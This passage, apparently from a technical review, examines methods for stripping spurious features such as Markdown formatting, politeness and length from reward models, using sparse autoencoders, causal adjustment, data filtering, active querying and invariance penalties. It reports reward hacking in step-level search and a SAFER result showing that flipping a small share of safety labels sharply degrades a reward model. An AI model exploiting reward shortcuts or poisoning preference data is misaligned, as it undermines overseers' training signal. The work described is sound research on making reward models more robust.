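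When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets the ten latents to zero, rebuilds the hidden state from the rest and passes it on to the next layer. The reward model needs no retraining. Sun and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, where format favours the better answer in Easy pairs, the worse one in Hard pairs and neither in Normal pairs. These are averages over six reward models:

| RM-Bench subset | No change | SteerRM | Subtracting the average difference |
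|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, as it should when a reward model loses a shortcut. The drop of 1.0 on Normal pairs suggests little other damage. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of the effect of style remained. Length probably explains part of the remaining gap, since it also differs between the styles and SteerRM did not target it.

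The last column comes from a test of whether the SAE is necessary. Instead of switching off latents, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states. Accuracy collapsed, and they concluded that sparse decomposition is necessary to remove the bias. The test does not show this, because it subtracts the same vector from every answer's hidden state, whether or not the answer is formatted. If the score were a linear function of the hidden state, this would change both scores in a pair equally and leave their ranking unchanged. A fairer test would remove from each hidden state only its own component in the direction of the difference.

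Each new bias needs its own set of pairs, and somebody has to think of the bias first. With 50 pairs, one reward model's average accuracy fell by 3.9 points and its Hard accuracy barely changed. With 100 pairs, Hard accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and with 500 it rose by 9.2. The procedure also worked for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and code pairs lowered a reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness latents raised it to 66.0%. All these tests measure accuracy on fixed answers, so Lamparth and colleagues' proof applies, and the bias may have moved to another feature instead of disappearing.

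### Working back from the reward model's mistakes

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) start from the reward model's mistakes and look for latents that accompany them, without naming a bias in advance. Their reward models score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. A language model proposes possible next steps, and a search keeps the four partial solutions with the highest scores. Sometimes a wrong step gets a high score, which they call reward hacking. One reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. Reward hacking occurred in 49.5% of the failed solutions.

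They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on each layer of the reward model, labelled steps as hacked or normal, and used a t-test to find latents whose average activation differed between the two groups. The new score averages over the values that such a latent usually takes:

adjusted score = Σ (score with the latent set to z) × (share of steps in which it equals z)

Suppose a latent for confident phrasing is 0 in 80% of steps and 2 in the rest, and a particular step would score 0.5 with the latent at 0 and 0.9 with it at 2. The step's adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, whether or not it is confidently phrased. Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. Like setting the latent to zero, it cancels the latent's influence, but it doesn't treat every step as if the feature were absent.

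Song and colleagues tested two reward models with three language models each. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school problems). MATH accuracy rose in all six combinations, by 2.0 to 3.6 points. Adjusting randomly chosen latents hardly changed the scores. These results are more informative than accuracy on fixed pairs because the search selects for high scores, so the reward model's errors can affect the results.

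The method requires someone to judge which steps are mathematically wrong, and training the reward model directly on those judgements might work as well. The selection rule is also less causal than the name suggests. Hacked steps have high scores by definition, while the normal group includes low-scoring steps, so a latent that rightly raises the score can also pass the t-test. Sparsity also contributes little to the improvement. In the only layer whose training Song and colleagues plot, an average of about 3,600 latents were still active at the end, compared with 192 in SARM.

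### Inspecting the comparisons

Latents can also help to find bad training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a top-k SAE on their hidden states. They looked for latents whose total activation differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o read texts that activate these latents and rated each latent's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 latents with the top rating, and called a latent safe if it was more active in chosen answers and unsafe if more active in rejected ones.

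Each comparison then gets a score. For each answer, the method subtracts the activation of the unsafe latents from that of the safe ones and divides the difference by the answer's length. The score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A low score suggests that the rater preferred the less safe answer, perhaps by mistake.

Deleting the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores and retraining raised accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Deleting a random 4% instead gave 93.0% for the smaller model and 94.3% for the larger one. The gains are small, and deleting more comparisons did not increase them.

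A test in the opposite direction gives much stronger evidence that the latents matter. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 0.5% of comparisons with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1%. With the top 5% reversed, it fell to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3%. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%, so the selected comparisons have an unusually large influence on what the model learns about safety. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could help an attacker.

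A low score does not always mean a bad label. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses, as if the request were about real poison. The comparison's negative score makes it a candidate for deletion, but it teaches the reward model not to reward needless refusals. Shi and colleagues say that deleting too much data discards rare borderline cases.

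### When one latent mixes wanted and unwanted content

All three methods treat each latent as a unit, so they cannot remove part of what it represents and keep the rest. For example, one latent that SteerRM's ranking selects responds to Markdown headings, code blocks and software installation instructions. Switching it off removes a formatting cue, but also some of the evidence about whether an answer contains code. Averaging over the latent's usual values, as in backdoor adjustment, would also remove both.

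Suppressing ten latents chosen for each reward model seems to do little damage, and accuracy on code even rose by 1.3 points on average. The damage was much greater when Sun and colleagues took the latents they had identified in one reward model and suppressed them in another, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Losing a formatting shortcut could explain those changes, but not why accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same format. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu used some of the same latents to score clarity or structure.

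SAFER has a subtler case, an "unsafe" latent that responds to text about avoiding violence and harm. It has that label because it is more active in rejected answers, such as a refusal to explain how to backstab an opponent in the video game *Dark Souls*. The latent seems to represent cautious language, which is right for some requests and wrong for others, so counting it as unsafe also counts against proper refusals. Shi and colleagues say that their filtering excludes latents with mixed meanings, but it did not exclude this one.

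The answer pairs show that a latent responds to format but not what else it responds to, so they cannot reveal the problem. A designer could add pairs with the same format but different quality, and leave alone any latent that responds to both kinds of difference. That would protect the wanted content but leave some of the bias in place. A larger dictionary might separate the two meanings, though Chanin and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have other faults.

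### New comparisons that break the correlation

Comparisons can separate two features without anyone naming either. For example, preferring a slow arm near the target to a fast arm far from it separates speed from distance, but such pairs are hard to find.

The Confusing Minigrid benchmark, from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, has six tasks set on a small grid. In three of them (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. A good agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water correlates with success, even though the agent can also get still water by stopping anywhere else. In the other three tasks, 90% of the training games share an accidental regularity that the test games lack, such as a goal in the same place or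 a yellow key.

The researchers fit a reward model to recordings from an almost random policy, a half-trained one and an expert. They limited recordings of poor performance to a tenth of the data, because failures are expensive to collect in the real world. This limit also makes counterexamples to the spurious feature scarce.

Their method, IMPEC, chooses its questions to learn as much as possible from these recordings. Its reward network has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, which shows how uncertain the reward still is. IMPEC keeps a ranked chain of recordings. It picks the new recording for which knowing its place in the chain would reduce the uncertainty most, then asks the rater to compare it with a few members of the chain until its place is clear. Finding a place among 30 recordings by repeated halving takes about five questions, and that place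 implies a comparison with all 30.

The baseline used all 300 of its questions (600 in the two harder tasks, Lava-Position and Go to Door) on random pairs. IMPEC had the same number of questions but used half of them, or a third in the harder tasks, to build the chain. The researchers then trained policies on the reward models. The table shows average true returns over five runs. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for IMPEC if the two methods were equally good.

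| Task | Baseline | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The researchers call this "not particularly strong" statistical evidence, and only the Lava-Position result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The averages depend mainly on how many runs failed outright because the reward model had learned the spurious goal. In a further test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the baseline six times (p = 0.08). Choosing informative pairs without building a chain also failed six times, so asking about uncertain cases was not enough by itself to reduce failures.

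With 900 random comparisons, some baseline runs still failed, but with 1,500, five times as many as IMPEC had asked for, the baseline became as reliable as IMPEC. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward learning still failed on most of their tasks even with 52,326 comparisons. The recordings in Confusing Minigrid came from policies at different stages of training, so they probably contained more evidence against the spurious feature, and enough random pairs would include it.

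IMPEC only ranks existing recordings, so if no agent ever stops away from the goal, no choice of questions will show that still water is irrelevant. The researchers also note that it is sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a recording belongs at the top of a chain of 30, but the rater wrongly places it below the fifteenth. Even if every later answer is correct, the recording ends up sixteenth, so one mistake produces 15 wrong comparisons.

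The experiments did not include a sparse layer, but the earlier theory suggests that one could help. With one relevant feature and enough data, an L1 penalty can remove a spurious feature as long as the two are not perfectly correlated, and a few counterexamples are enough to break a perfect correlation. When one spurious feature correlates with several relevant ones, as length does, the counterexamples would have to weaken the correlations much further before L1 could select the right features.

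### Comparing environments

If the examples come from several sources, or environments, a spurious feature may be identifiable because it predicts the labels better in one environment than in another. Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is a standard test of this idea. The correct label depends on the shape of the digit, but the experimenters reverse a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test. Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, and a sparse model that could keep only one of the two features would keep colour.

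Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty for each environment, equal to the squared slope of that environment's loss with respect to the model's final layer. A slope of zero means that no small change to that layer would improve predictions there. A model that relies on shape can have a slope of zero in both environments, but one that relies on colour cannot, because the right amount of confidence in colour is different at 90% and at 80%.

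This penalty stops working when a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Such a network has no loss left to reduce in any environment, so every slope is zero no matter which features it uses. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this happens in a linear model with more features than training examples. They limit the network to a share of its connections throughout training, half in their algorithm, and learn which ones to keep, so the network has less room to memorise the examples.

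They tested each ingredient separately on 50,000 images, using networks with 640 units per hidden layer:

| Training method | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.6% |
| Sparse only | 23.5% |
| IRM only | 60.2% |
| Sparse and IRM | 73.6% |
| Ordinary, on images without the colour cue | 74.5% |

Sparsity added less than one point by itself but more than 13 when combined with IRM. In networks with 160 units per layer, where memorising is harder, it added only 1.5 points to IRM. Sparsity therefore helps by stopping the large network from bypassing the IRM penalty, while the environments supply the information about which feature to drop. Another test confirmed that the sparse model's hidden layer no longer contained the colour. A small network could recover the colour from the IRM model's hidden layer 89% of the time, but from the sparse model's only 50% of the time, which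 is no better than chance.

It also matters when the network is made sparse. On pictures of objects with coloured backgrounds, a method that trains a dense network and then prunes it reached 58.4%, compared with 72.5% for plain IRM and 87.4% for Sparse IRM. Zhou and colleagues explain that dense training can put most of the weight on spurious features, and pruning then permanently discards the relevant ones. The same could happen to a reward model that is trained normally and made sparse later.

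These are image classifiers, so using the method for rewards would mean sorting the comparisons into environments, for example by the policy that produced the clips. The theory assumes that each spurious feature's relation to the label differs noticeably between environments. If speed is equally correlated with closeness in both sets of clips, training will keep speed as a feature. Training may also discard a feature that some raters care about. For example, if one group of raters likes short answers and another is indifferent to length, the value of brevity varies between the groups, so training may discard it.

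### Experts who reach the same goal differently

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies invariance to rewards learned from expert behaviour instead of comparisons. The paper treats each expert, or group of experts, as an environment. If most of the demonstrations come from experts who share a habit, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can learn a reward for the habit instead of the goal.

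For a reward that is a weighted sum of learned features, their penalty for each group is the squared size of

group's average features − policy's average features

The feature-selection methods described earlier use the same difference to adjust the weights, but for all experts together. Here, the penalty shapes the features instead, so that one reward can account for every group, including small ones.

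They first tested this on a grid where three groups of experts take different paths to the same corner and one group supplies most of the demonstrations. With no penalty or a squared penalty, the learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations and partly failed to produce a sensible policy. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward took all the paths into account. This comparison is based on pictures of the learned rewards, not on scores.

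The second test used five simulated robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward, changed physical properties such as body mass and friction, and trained a new policy on that reward. They compared the invariance penalty with a smoothness penalty, which limits how quickly the reward can change as its inputs change. Penalising the spectral norm, the most that a layer can stretch its input, has a similar effect. When they varied body mass, the invariance penalty improved the true return in three of the five robots and did no harm in the other two. Squared and smoothness penalties don't distinguish a habit from a goal, so the improvement plausibly came from the information about which expert produced each demonstration.

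Two details weaken the result. The researchers chose the penalty strengths separately for each robot based on how well the policies performed, which a designer without the true reward could not do. The robot "experts" were trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions, so they differed much less than people with different habits would. The experiments also did not use an L1 penalty, so they give no evidence about combining invariance with a sparse reward.

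The method assumes that all the experts are at least partly pursuing the same reward, and that the data record which expert produced each demonstration. It removes only habits that differ between experts.

### Separating causal from non-causal factors

CausalRM, the reward model that Yang and colleagues propose, divides a language model's hidden state into causal and non-causal factors and lets only the causal ones affect the score. This division doesn't determine which features are spurious. Training on the comparisons alone wouldn't necessarily classify length as non-causal, because length helps to predict the labels just as a relevant feature does. The split therefore has to rely on a further assumption about how the factors relate to each other and to the labels. The causal penalty that Hong and colleagues tested also depended on added information, since the experimenters labelled the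 shortcut for it. A sparse layer on top of the causal factors would reduce their number, but if length had already been classified as causal, the layer would keep length for as long as it helped to predict the labels.
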